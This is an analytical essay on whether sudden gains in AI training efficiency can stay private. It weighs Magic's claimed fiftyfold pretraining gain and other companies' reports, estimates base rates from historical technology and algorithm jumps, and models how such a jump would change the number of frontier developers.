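Methods that are still secret don't appear in Cloutier and colleagues' evidence, so it can't establish their claim that "Nothing stays secret forever". Suppose developers made ten secret discoveries two years ago, and rivals copied six of them after four months while the other four remain secret. Outsiders who studied the six would report that discoveries stay secret for an average of four months, but the true average for all ten would be at least a year.

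Reasoning training was also unusually easy for outsiders to notice. The model paused before answering, wrote much longer answers and was much better at mathematics, and OpenAI announced that reinforcement learning was responsible. A better way of filtering text might halve the compute needed for pre-training without any such signs. Users would see a somewhat better or cheaper model, which they might attribute to more chips or to ordinary progress.

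Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that make training more efficient, usually by about 1.2 times, sometimes by 2 times and "every once in a while" by about 10 times. Outsiders can match few of these to a known method, so they can't tell how long most of them stayed private. The companies may not know either, because two of them could find the same improvement, keep it to themselves, and each believe it was ahead.

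## Companies' own reports of private gains

Magic is a startup that wants to build AI for writing software and doing AI research. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), it reported that its methods match the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less training compute. The run that matched it cost about $0.5 million and used half as much compute as GPT-3. At the same price per operation, pre-training DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost roughly $25–30 million. A run ten times larger, which cost Magic about $4 million, beat every open base model that the company tested.

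### From prediction error to a multiplier

A base model has finished pre-training but has had no post-training. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to The Decoder. Base models react strongly to the wording of a question, so Magic measured how well they predict text instead of asking them questions. The unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = sum of −log₂(p) over all tokens / length of the text in bytes

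Here p is the probability the model gave to each correct token, and a byte is about one English character. If the model gave a four-character token a 50% chance, the result is 1 bit over 4 bytes, or 0.25 bits per byte. At a 25% chance, it is 0.5 bits per byte. Lower values are better. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens of different lengths.

Small differences in bits per byte can affect the quality of a model's text. *Parameter Golf* (leon2k2k2k) shows two tiny models continuing the same passage about a cancelled insurance policy. The one scoring 1.22 bits per byte breaks down into a long string of the letter y, while the one scoring 1.06 produces a readable sentence about creditors.

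Magic trained its current recipe with four amounts of compute, from roughly 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. On private computer code, the models scored 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. Magic fitted a scaling law to such scores and used it to compare its recipe with each rival:

multiplier = rival's training compute / compute at which Magic's curve reaches the rival's score

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202 on the same code. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took 6 × 48.9 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic's curve reaches 0.202 at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the multiplier is 48.

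The curve is nearly flat in this range, so the multiplier is sensitive to small errors. Between Magic's two largest runs, ten times more compute lowered the code score by only 0.008. If DeepSeek's model had scored 0.200 instead of 0.202, the multiplier would have been about 27. Magic found faults in some of the software for running open models, so it tested rival models on several systems and had Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, verify their scores. It doesn't report a similar outside check of its own model.

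### Why the multiplier ranges from 12 to 127

Magic compared its recipe with two models from DeepSeek, one from Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) and one from Nvidia (Nemotron 3 Ultra).

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 29× | 31× | 47× |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45× | 24× | 41× | 35× |
| Mathematics papers | 21× | 12× | 16× | 22× |
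| Physics papers | 29× | 16× | 29× | 24× |
| Engineering papers | 48× | 26× | 49× | 38× |
| Computer science papers | 120× | 62× | 108× | 69× |
| Mathematical reasoning | 127× | 72× | 58× | 15× |

The "more than 10x" in Magic's title holds for every comparison in the table. The figure of 50 comes from comparisons with one rival on two of the tests.

Magic chose both the training data and the tests, and it deliberately favored software and AI research over subjects like local news and sport. That probably explains much of the difference between the gains on computer science papers (120×) and mathematics papers (21×), since a better algorithm should help with both. The gain on mathematics papers may therefore be a better guide to how much the recipe would help a developer with other priorities.

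The test of mathematical reasoning has a different weakness, which is that it measures how well a model predicts another AI's reasoning. Magic had a newer model, Kimi K3, write solutions to private problems, and kept those with correct answers. A model trained on a lot of machine-written reasoning could therefore do well on the test without being much better at mathematics. The multiplier is 127 against DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 15 against Nemotron 3 Ultra.

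Magic took sensible precautions against memorization by removing test documents that shared a 96-character passage with its training data or were otherwise too similar to it. It couldn't do the same for its rivals' training data, but any test text there would have made the rivals look better and Magic's multiplier smaller. These precautions don't stop a company from training on text that resembles its tests, and one of the tests was Magic's own codebase.

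The compute comparison may also be somewhat unfair to DeepSeek. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would make the best use of training compute, because a smaller model costs less to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on about 675 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 60 in the example that Gundlach and colleagues calculated from DeepMind's scaling law. Magic gives no parameter or token counts for its own models, so outsiders can't tell whether it made the same trade-off. A difference in this trade-off probably explains only a small part of a fiftyfold gap, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole multiplier to better methods.

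### What happens on actual tasks

Low prediction error doesn't guarantee good answers. Magic remarks that Nemotron 3 Ultra outpredicts DeepSeek V4 Pro "across the board", yet did worse on benchmarks after post-training, which Magic suspects was weaker. (Magic's own charts put DeepSeek slightly ahead on code and on most of the research papers, so the lead was not that broad.)

Magic also briefly trained its models with reinforcement learning and tested them on 400 private competition math problems. The larger model solved 72%, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%, and the smaller model, which supports the claim of a fiftyfold gain, solved 31%.

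The comparison favors DeepSeek in one respect, because Magic presumes that DeepSeek had orders of magnitude more compute for reinforcement learning. With equal post-training, the smaller model might do much better. But the task results directly support a smaller claim. Magic's larger model used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training, about a sixth as much as DeepSeek's, and beat it on one mathematics test. A sixfold gain is far smaller than a 50-fold one, though it would still be valuable and might be an underestimate.

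### How much of the gain is private?

The table includes only open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release their base models, so Magic couldn't measure them. Any of those companies might already use similar methods.

Magic's gain looks smaller against models newer than Kimi K2. Magic reads other developers' reports as implying that, compared with Kimi K2, Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient and Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient. Magic's 31-fold gain over Kimi K2 on code would therefore be about 12-fold over Kimi K3 and 9-fold over Muse Spark. On mathematics papers, the gains would be about 6-fold and 5-fold. These figures are very approximate because they combine measurements that three companies made in different ways. If they are about right, Magic leads the newer models by between eight months and a bit over a year of progress, using Anson Ho's best guess that efficiency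 improves tenfold a year.

The gain may also have been less sudden inside the company. Magic trained a small model in late 2024, and its first attempts to scale up kept failing. It attributes its later progress to "tens of changes" in the network, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiplied. Its successive full-scale runs were 1.9, 11 and 24 times more efficient, each compared with the run before, or about 505 times in all. Forty changes that each improved efficiency 1.17-fold could produce that total, which is close to the routine 1.2-fold improvements that Amodei described.

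If the figures are comparable, Magic's first run in that series was about ten times less efficient than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so part of the 505-fold improvement was catching up. Progress was still fast. Magic dates the last step, a 24-fold gain, to between July and September 2026. At the usual rate of tenfold a year, a gain of that size would take about 17 months. Some of the changes behind it may have been ready earlier but not used until the next large run.

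Magic also found that many methods that help tiny models, including ones from the NanoGPT speedrun, don't help large ones. Its larger run at least tested the recipe at a substantial size, though still below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Hyperstition, another developer, is withholding methods that it says scale to the frontier. Outsiders have much less to question in this claim than in Magic's, because Magic published which tests and rivals it chose.

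### Meta and Moonshot AI

Larger companies also report efficiency gains, usually over their own earlier models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's new recipe can match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta rebuilt its pre-training methods over nine months, then measured the result by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models. The figure is therefore an extrapolation, and the report doesn't give those models' sizes.

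Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, a year before Muse Spark. A tenfold gain in a year would exactly match Ho's rate, but it would be more than a year ahead of schedule if the normal rate is threefold. Using Maverick as the baseline also makes the gain look larger. If the new recipe is more than 10 times as efficient as Maverick's but only 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, then Kimi K2 was already at least three times as efficient as Maverick. Much of Meta's gain would then consist of catching up with a Chinese competitor.

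Outside tests of Muse Spark can't settle this. *Life After Llama* reports that the model ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and that Meta did not disclose its size, design, training data or methods. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, it scored 1,427 points against 1,676 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. These scores show that Meta built a competitive model, but it could have done so with an efficient recipe or with a lot of compute.

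Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a smaller gain, of about 2.5-fold in "overall scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 a year later, so this is close to the slowest of the estimated yearly trends. The company credits three changes to the network, along with better training methods and data:

- Kimi Delta Attention replaces ordinary attention in three-quarters of the attention layers. It keeps a memory of fixed size, so its cost grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.
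- Attention Residuals let a layer draw on the results of much earlier layers, instead of only what the layer before passes on.
- A sparser mixture of experts uses 16 of 896 experts for each token.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that, in outside tests, Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA and second to Claude Fable 5 on another test of office work. But Kimi K3 also activates about 104 billion parameters for each token, over three times as many as Kimi K2, so a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency was only one reason it was so much better than its predecessor.

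Moonshot's gain is hardly private either. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company explained its design in 47 pages and released software that lets other developers copy parts of it. The design borrows heavily from DeepSeek. Moonshot may have other methods it hasn't described, but rivals can study the ones it credits for the gain.

### Subquadratic and the cost of attention

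A company's headline efficiency figure may describe only one part of a model. Subquadratic, a Miami startup, announced that its model SubQ 1.1 Small needs 64.5 times less compute than dense attention when it reads a million tokens. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, shows that this figure counts only the arithmetic of the attention mechanism. The saving falls to 8-fold at 128,000 tokens and 2.1-fold at 32,000, and developers usually do most of their pre-training on even shorter texts.

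If attention makes up a share a of all the arithmetic, and a new method makes it s times cheaper, then

total saving = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

If attention takes a fifth of the arithmetic, cutting attention's arithmetic 64.5-fold would reduce the total only about 1.25-fold, and a 2.1-fold cut would reduce the total 1.12-fold. Magic says that attention and similar operations account for a minority of the arithmetic in its own models and the ones it tested. The saving would be much larger in training on very long documents, where attention accounts for most of the arithmetic.

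Subquadratic also started from an existing open model, replacing its attention mechanism and continuing the training. Much of the resulting model's knowledge came from a training run that someone else paid for, so its scores are weak evidence of how cheaply the new mechanism could produce a strong model. The report describes what the mechanism should achieve but not how it works.

In this case, researchers at Appen, a data company that Subquadratic engaged, ran outside tests. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, found the kernel 56 times faster than FlashAttention-2, a fast version of ordinary attention, at a million tokens. A month later, Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026), in *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval*, tested the newer model on finding information in long texts, programming, business tasks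 and science questions. The Next Web reported that the company's first announcement had drawn comparisons with Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, and that the test results backed up much of the announcement. The results support the company's claims about speed and long documents, but none of the tests measured whether there is a large saving in ordinary pre-training.

Attention methods that use less compute can also have weaknesses that appear only later. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, combined such a method with ordinary attention in one model, then returned to ordinary attention in the next. According to Ramirez and colleagues, its hybrids had matched the ordinary design on standard benchmarks but were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale.

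### Telling a private gain from a selective comparison

A company could show that its gain is real without revealing its method. It could give an outside evaluator the base model and the records of the training run, and let the evaluator choose the tests after training finished. The evaluator would also need to count any compute the company used to generate training text with other models.

Magic could make its comparison more convincing by fitting a curve for each rival too. At present it compares a fitted curve for its own recipe with single models that their developers built for other purposes. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published enough about their designs for someone to train small versions at several sizes on the same data as Magic's models, using the most efficient balance of model size and amount of data for each. Any gap that remained would come from the training method. If the gap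 mostly disappeared, the advantage would come from the data or from how the original developers traded training cost against running cost. A private gain from a dataset would probably be limited to the subjects the dataset covers.

Giving both base models the same post-training would then show whether lower prediction error leads to better work. If Magic's $0.5 million model matches DeepSeek's, it should score about the same after equal reinforcement learning, on tasks well outside code and mathematics. Magic has also extended its scaling curve beyond its largest run, and a run at 10²⁵ FLOP could test that prediction. A result well above the curve would suggest that the advantage shrinks with scale.

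Even a gain that passed all these tests might not be private, because a closed developer could have found it first. The best public evidence that none had would be a series of models from one company that match the closed frontier on ordinary tasks with far less compute, while rivals with more chips fail to do the same. Outsiders would also have to rule out distillation. Magic says it intends to release its model, which would at least let outsiders compare it with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

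## Base rates and forecasts of a sudden private gain

Magic announced its gain, but a developer with a larger one might keep it secret. One way to estimate the chance of a sudden private gain is from how often large gains have happened before. A rough calculation from the history of language models puts the chance of a private gain of tenfold or more at about 2% to 12% over the next three years. That estimate depends on a single past event, the Transformer, and on a guess about secrecy. Other technologies provide more events to count, but none is very much like AI training.

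### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Most were in trends too erratic for a jump to stand out. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons.

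About 32% of the trends had at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress. That share is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts started from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, counted "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

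These shares cover long stretches of history. AI Impacts found about one clear jump worth a century of progress for every thousand years of a trend, or a 0.3% chance in three years. But it ignored jumps worth less than ten years of progress, such as a tenfold gain in training efficiency, and these smaller jumps are presumably more common.

The study is more useful for showing which kinds of trend jump.

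| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10+ years | With a jump of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A record is easier to break if the result doesn't have to be useful. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners apparently never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, compared with a previous known record of about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit targets smaller than a city. Training efficiency is more like the cotton gin's output, since developers work on it directly and it saves them money. That is a reason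 to expect fewer jumps, although six trends are not much evidence.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines what caused the ten largest jumps. Several occurred when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years after 1903 but could not fly across the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when Alcock and Brown made the crossing about four times as fast as the quickest ocean liner. Years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes therefore produced a sudden jump in the record for transatlantic speed.

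A training method whose gain grows with compute could behave the same way, beating the standard method as soon as somebody could afford a large enough run. Grace also points out that anyone following rocket progress could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles. A developer that tests its methods at several sizes might similarly predict a jump, while outsiders would see only the finished model.

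Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a large private gain, because the United States developed them in secret. Weight for weight, the first ones were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, while the best earlier explosives were about twice as powerful as TNT. Grace lists several possible reasons for this jump, including newly discovered physics, a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material. By the time people understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge investment. AI companies are already spending heavily on training, so a new idea is less likely to come with such a sharp rise in effort.

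AI Impacts checked two trends in AI. It found no sudden jump worth ten or more years of progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012. A jump worth one or two years could easily have happened in either.

### Jumps in algorithms

Other algorithms are probably a better comparison than ships and guns. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collects competition results, ratings and records for game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization problems such as scheduling, machine learning, and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of determining whether any combination of yes-or-no values makes a logical formula true.

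Progress in most of these areas was gradual and fairly smooth over periods of several years. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year for three decades. Faster hardware accounted for roughly half the progress in each game.

Progress varied widely around these averages. SAT programs improved by 5–15% a year overall, but over two years some problems became hardly any quicker to solve, while others took a tiny fraction of the time they had before. Some new versions of optimization software brought more than five times as much improvement as others. A developer that cares about one kind of task could therefore see a jump much larger than the broad average.

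Grace's data ended in 2013, and AI Impacts says it has not updated the findings since. Within three years, DeepMind's AlphaGo had broken the trend in Go, so three decades of steady progress were a poor guide to the next few years. AlexNet had already surprised researchers in 2012 with an error rate of 15% when everyone else was getting 25%. Yann LeCun, who pioneered the kind of network AlexNet used, credited a very efficient program for graphics chips and eight months of trying tricks. In an email that Grace quotes, he described the underlying method as well established.

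Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found a much less even pattern. They used 57 textbooks to identify 113 families of algorithms, each made up of the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers to find when each family improved. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it made the number of steps grow more slowly as the problem got larger.

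About half of the algorithm families barely improved, while 14% improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so progress typically came in one or two large steps separated by long gaps.

The size of a step depends on the size of the problem. If an old method takes n² steps to process n items and a new one takes n × log₂(n), then

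speed-up = n / log₂(n)

This is about 100-fold for a thousand items and 50,000-fold for a million. The Transformer's advantage also grows with scale, though far more slowly.

Sherry and Thompson estimate that when the best known method for a problem takes n² steps to process n items, the chance of someone finding a method that takes only n steps is 0.5% a year, or about 1.5% over three years. With a million items, that improvement would cut the number of steps by a factor of a million. A tenfold gain should be easier to find, but their method can't be used to estimate its probability because they left out improvements that don't change how the number of steps grows with the number of items.

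Their algorithms also differ from AI training because they solve problems with exact answers. Some algorithm families stopped improving because their best algorithm was already as good as mathematically possible, whereas nobody knows the least compute needed to produce a given language model.

The two studies can be reconciled because Grace mostly measured whole programs, in which many small changes average out, while Sherry and Thompson looked at single algorithms. A training recipe has dozens of parts, so its efficiency should usually improve gradually, with an occasional jump when someone replaces a central part.

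### The dispute over sudden progress

AI researchers have argued for years about whether AI will advance suddenly, and in particular whether a large advance can arrive before weaker versions of it have alerted everyone else. The debate is mostly about AI that transforms the whole economy, a much bigger change than a tenfold saving in training, but the same question matters for sudden gains in training efficiency.

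Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a sudden private gain is unlikely. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to make than the invention itself, so somebody will usually make it first. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it ever doubles in a single year. Applied to training, his argument implies that a new idea would usually produce a threefold gain before a tenfold one, and that competitors would start working on the same idea after the smaller gain.

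The historical record mostly supports him. Even among trends that AI Impacts chose because they might contain jumps, two-thirds had no clear jump equal to a century or more of progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of British economic output, in which the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve.

Christiano also believes that AI researchers quickly get close to the best results their hardware and data allow. In 2018 he guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a big budget and the computers, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match that year's AI within about three years. If he is right, few large gains are left to find at any one time.

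Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, replied to Christiano's essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agrees that every invention has precursors, but doubts that they are nearly as useful as the invention itself. AlphaGo contained little that was new, yet it played Go far better than expected from the trend. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it was of little use. Yudkowsky also implies that no precursor to Bitcoin had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

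Yudkowsky relies particularly on the example of human evolution. He argues that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world, so a small change in design must have made an enormous difference. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build reactors or spacecraft, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, and that qualities people work on directly tend to improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky considers this a reason why AI might differ from evolution, but not evidence that it will progress smoothly.

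Christiano's argument in this exchange seems the stronger one for training efficiency. Developers are trying directly to save compute, and a method that saves half as much as another is still worth having. The main exception is a method that works only at large scale, because it may do harm at small scale. Sparse attention is a mild example, since it did much less harm in the larger of Sanderson and colleagues' two models.

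Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work more like the brain, shares Christiano's view that researchers soon get most of what a method can give, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the modest improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer fit this view. A completely new kind of algorithm might therefore go from unimpressive to extremely capable very quickly. Byrnes guesses that this would take up to 30 person-years, which a small team could manage.

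Byrnes's best evidence is the human brain, which learns without a data center. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that a single gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run an AI as capable and as fast as a person. One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone should have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he says it does happen, and gives Bitcoin and suitcases with wheels as examples.

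Another problem with Byrnes's scenario is that thousands of researchers can test a method that needs little compute, so many of them have already had the chance to find it. Yudkowsky's examples don't have this problem. Several newer designs, such as Mamba, have roughly matched the Transformer without substantially beating it. A large gain that appears only in very large training runs seems more likely, but rivals with similar compute could find it too.

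### A rough estimate

The following calculation is an illustration and not a published forecast. It treats large gains as random events that happen at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ per year, then

chance of at least one in t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

The Transformer probably improved training efficiency at least tenfold between 2012 and 2023, the period that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. One such gain in eleven years gives a rate (λ) of 1/11 per year and a 24% chance of another within three years.

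The gain also has to stay private, meaning that no rival has it for about a year. A reasonable range for the probability of this is 10% to 50%. It could be low, because Google published the Transformer and a rival matched many of o1's results within about four months. However, companies now publish less than they did, and outsiders cannot count the secrets they have kept. Multiplying 24% by this range gives roughly 2% to 12%.

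Reasoning training might count as a second event, since Epoch AI credits early reasoning models with a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. It appeared in 2024, so counting it means extending the period to 2026. The chance of a large gain then rises to 35%. But reasoning training might not count, because much of its benefit comes from extra computation when the model answers. In that case, the three additional years without a large gain lower the chance to 19%.

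| Large gains counted | Chance of another within three years | Chance that it also stays private |
|---|---|---|
| One in 11 years (2012–2023) | 24% | 2–12% |
| One in 14 years (2012–2026) | 19% | 2–10% |
| Two in 14 years, with reasoning training | 35% | 3–17% |
| Three in 7 years, one reading of Amodei's remark | 72% | 7–36% |

The last row comes from Amodei's statement that frontier companies find gains of about tenfold "every once in a while". Byrnes suggests, as an example, that this could mean three times ever. Amodei had worked on Transformer language models for about seven years at the time. If those gains were real and sudden, a private jump would be much more likely, especially since outsiders can't identify most of them.

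Byrnes doubts that they were all gains in training efficiency. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems with the connections between them cut the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get the share back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times faster without reducing the number of operations. Anyone who counts that speedup as better methods and also counts the new chips at full value has counted part of the same improvement twice.

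The uncertainty within each row is also very large. The 24% figure is based on only one event in eleven years, so its standard 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 78%. That event, the Transformer, may not qualify, because estimates of its gain at the time range from about 7-fold to 77-fold, and a 7-fold gain would be too small. But the Chinchilla correction might qualify in the largest training runs, where the calculated gain reaches about 46-fold.

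The count also leaves out any large gain that a company has kept secret, which biases the result downwards by an unknown amount. Forecasters also could not score a prediction about a secret gain until it became public.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four. This forecast covers a different event from a sudden private gain, since a fast takeoff would be a far larger change than a tenfold saving in training and could happen without any company having a private gain. It does show that the leading advocate of gradual progress considered a sudden change quite possible.

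### When AI does the research

A yearly rate is a poor guide if the amount of research done each year changes a lot. AI agents can already do some of this research, although in the NanoGPT speedrun they were better at tuning and combining known methods than at inventing new ones.

If AI let every developer do twice as much research, and large gains arrived twice as often, the 24% chance would rise to 42%. That estimate may be too high, because the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Sherry and Thompson found that improvements to known algorithms became less common after the 1970s, possibly for that reason.

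Limited compute could also hold AI researchers back. Using an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought calculates that training efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025, but would have doubled only every 13 months if developers had kept training at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even that slower progress came almost entirely from the Transformer. AI researchers who could run only small experiments might have little chance of finding another method like it.

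A company could still get far ahead through many small improvements, without a single large discovery. If its AI researchers raised training efficiency a hundredfold in one year while its rivals managed tenfold, it would gain a tenfold lead. Epoch AI explains that whether this process keeps accelerating depends on the returns to software research, meaning how much software progress each increase in research effort produces. When the returns are above 1, better AI researchers speed up progress enough to sustain the acceleration. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1, so past jumps may be a poor guide if research becomes fully automated.

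AI researchers might also find algorithms that are much better in theory but don't make training any cheaper. A faster way to solve SAT problems, for example, would not directly help, because most of the computation in training a language model is multiplying large matrices.

An algorithm that is better in theory may not even speed up SAT in practice. Suppose an old method takes 2^(n/10) steps for a problem with n variables and a new one takes 2^(10√n). The new method is faster only when n is above 10,000, and at that point both need 2^1000 steps, which no computer could ever complete. (These formulas are made up to show the principle.)

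Matrix multiplication has the same problem. Since 1990, researchers have known of methods that need far fewer steps for sufficiently large matrices. But these methods multiply the number of steps by such a large constant that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation. They found that most algorithms whose steps they could count don't have this drawback, but matrix multiplication is the operation that matters most in training.

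Automated research could also make gains harder to keep private, because developers with similarly capable AI researchers might make the same discoveries at about the same time. That would offset some of the extra risk from faster research. If AI made large gains twice as frequent but halved the chance that each stayed private, the estimate would be about 2% to 11%, almost the same as before.

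## How a jump would change the number of frontier developers

A sudden gain in training efficiency could leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, add a newcomer, or cut the number to one. This depends mainly on who gets the gain and how much compute they already use. If everyone gets the same gain, more developers can match today's best models, but the best models improve too. If the largest developer keeps the gain to itself, its rivals can fall behind the frontier even if their own models don't get worse.

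### The access effect and the performance effect

Better efficiency helps small and large developers at the same time, and Pilz and colleagues built a simple model to work out the consequences. A developer spends i dollars on training. The price of computing determines how many operations b that money buys, and the developer's methods determine the performance p that those operations produce. In the extended version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues write this as

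b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h stands for hardware and f_a for methods. Both functions rise over time. An efficiency jump is a sudden rise in f_a while f_h stays the same.

If a level of performance costs $100 million to reach and efficiency then improves tenfold, developers with budgets between $10 million and $100 million can reach that level for the first time (the access effect). A developer that still spends $100 million gets a better model than before (the performance effect). On a graph of performance against spending, both effects come from the same shift of the curve, which can be read as a move to the left or a move upwards.

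The model has three types of actor. Large compute investors try to build the best models, secondary actors spend substantial amounts without aiming for the frontier, and compute-limited actors, such as academics and individuals, can afford very little compute. As efficiency improves, the three groups reach a new ability in that order. By the time the last group reaches it, the large investors have moved on to something better, so access spreads without changing the order.

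Abilities sometimes appear over a narrow range of performance, as three-digit addition did in language models. If an efficiency gain makes such an ability possible for the first time, probably only the large investors can use it, and they may have a monopoly for a while.

A performance ceiling has the opposite effect. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing to gain from a more efficient method, while smaller developers can use it to catch up. The ceiling may also come from the task, as with a voice-control app that needs only a fixed list of commands and doesn't improve much when its model learns rarer words. Leaders can still keep their customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance because people already use products that contain their models.

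Pilz and colleagues get these results by assuming that each actor's spending stays constant, that actors can use only models they train themselves, and that everyone shares efficiency gains equally. A private gain breaks the last assumption because it gives one developer a better f_a than the others. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to make most such discoveries, since these investors can hire the best researchers, and conclude that private advances will widen the gap. Some large companies also design their own chips, which may give them a private advantage in f_h. But a small developer can also make a discovery, as Magic says it has, and its private gain would narrow the gap.

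### Counting developers before and after a jump

Suppose three developers train with 10²⁷ FLOP, five with 10²⁶ and thirty with 10²⁵. The frontier includes every developer with at least a tenth of the highest effective compute, so the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and eight developers qualify. Then someone finds a method that makes training ten times more efficient.

| Who has the tenfold gain | Frontier developers | Developers at or above the old bar |
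|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 8 |
| Everyone | 8 | 38 |
| One of the three largest | 3 | 8 |
| One of the five | 8 | 8 |
| One of the thirty | 9 | 9 |

If everyone shares the gain, all 38 developers can train models that only eight could train before. But the threshold for the frontier also rises tenfold, so only eight developers are still at the frontier. The count of 38 is more relevant to concerns about a particular dangerous ability, and the count of eight to the question of who builds the best models.

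If one of the three largest developers keeps the gain to itself, its effective compute rises to 10²⁸ and the bar rises to 10²⁷. The other two large developers only just qualify, and the five with 10²⁶ drop out, although they can still train the same models as before. If the two rivals then copy the method, there are still three frontier developers. The number returns to eight only when the other five get the method too.

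If one of the five smaller frontier developers makes a private gain, it draws level with the three largest, so four developers share the top position and the total stays at eight. If one of the thirty developers outside the frontier makes the gain instead, its effective compute rises to 10²⁶ and it becomes the ninth frontier developer. The same discovery can concentrate the frontier or broaden it, depending on who makes it.

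The example is sensitive to the numbers chosen. The five start exactly at the bar, so even a 1.1-fold private gain by a leader would exclude them. If they had 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, they would remain frontier developers until the leader's gain passed threefold. A leader with a private gain slightly above tenfold would be the only frontier developer.

A small developer needs a very large efficiency gain to reach the frontier. Magic's largest training run used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if its reported 50-fold gain held for every kind of task, its effective compute would be 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the frontier threshold in this example.

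### When larger developers gain more

We have assumed so far that the gain is the same at every scale. However, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new method's gain grows at the same rate, from 10-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP to 24-fold at 10²⁶ and 58-fold at 10²⁷.

| Who has the growing gain | Best effective compute | Frontier developers |
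|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.8 × 10²⁸ | 3 |
| One of the three largest | 5.8 × 10²⁸ | 1 |
| One of the five | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 4 |
| One of the thirty | 10²⁷ | 9 |

Publishing this method would shrink the frontier from eight developers to three. The three largest developers would become 58 times more efficient and the other five 24 times, so the gap between the two groups would grow from 10-fold to 24-fold. All 38 developers could still reach the old frontier threshold.

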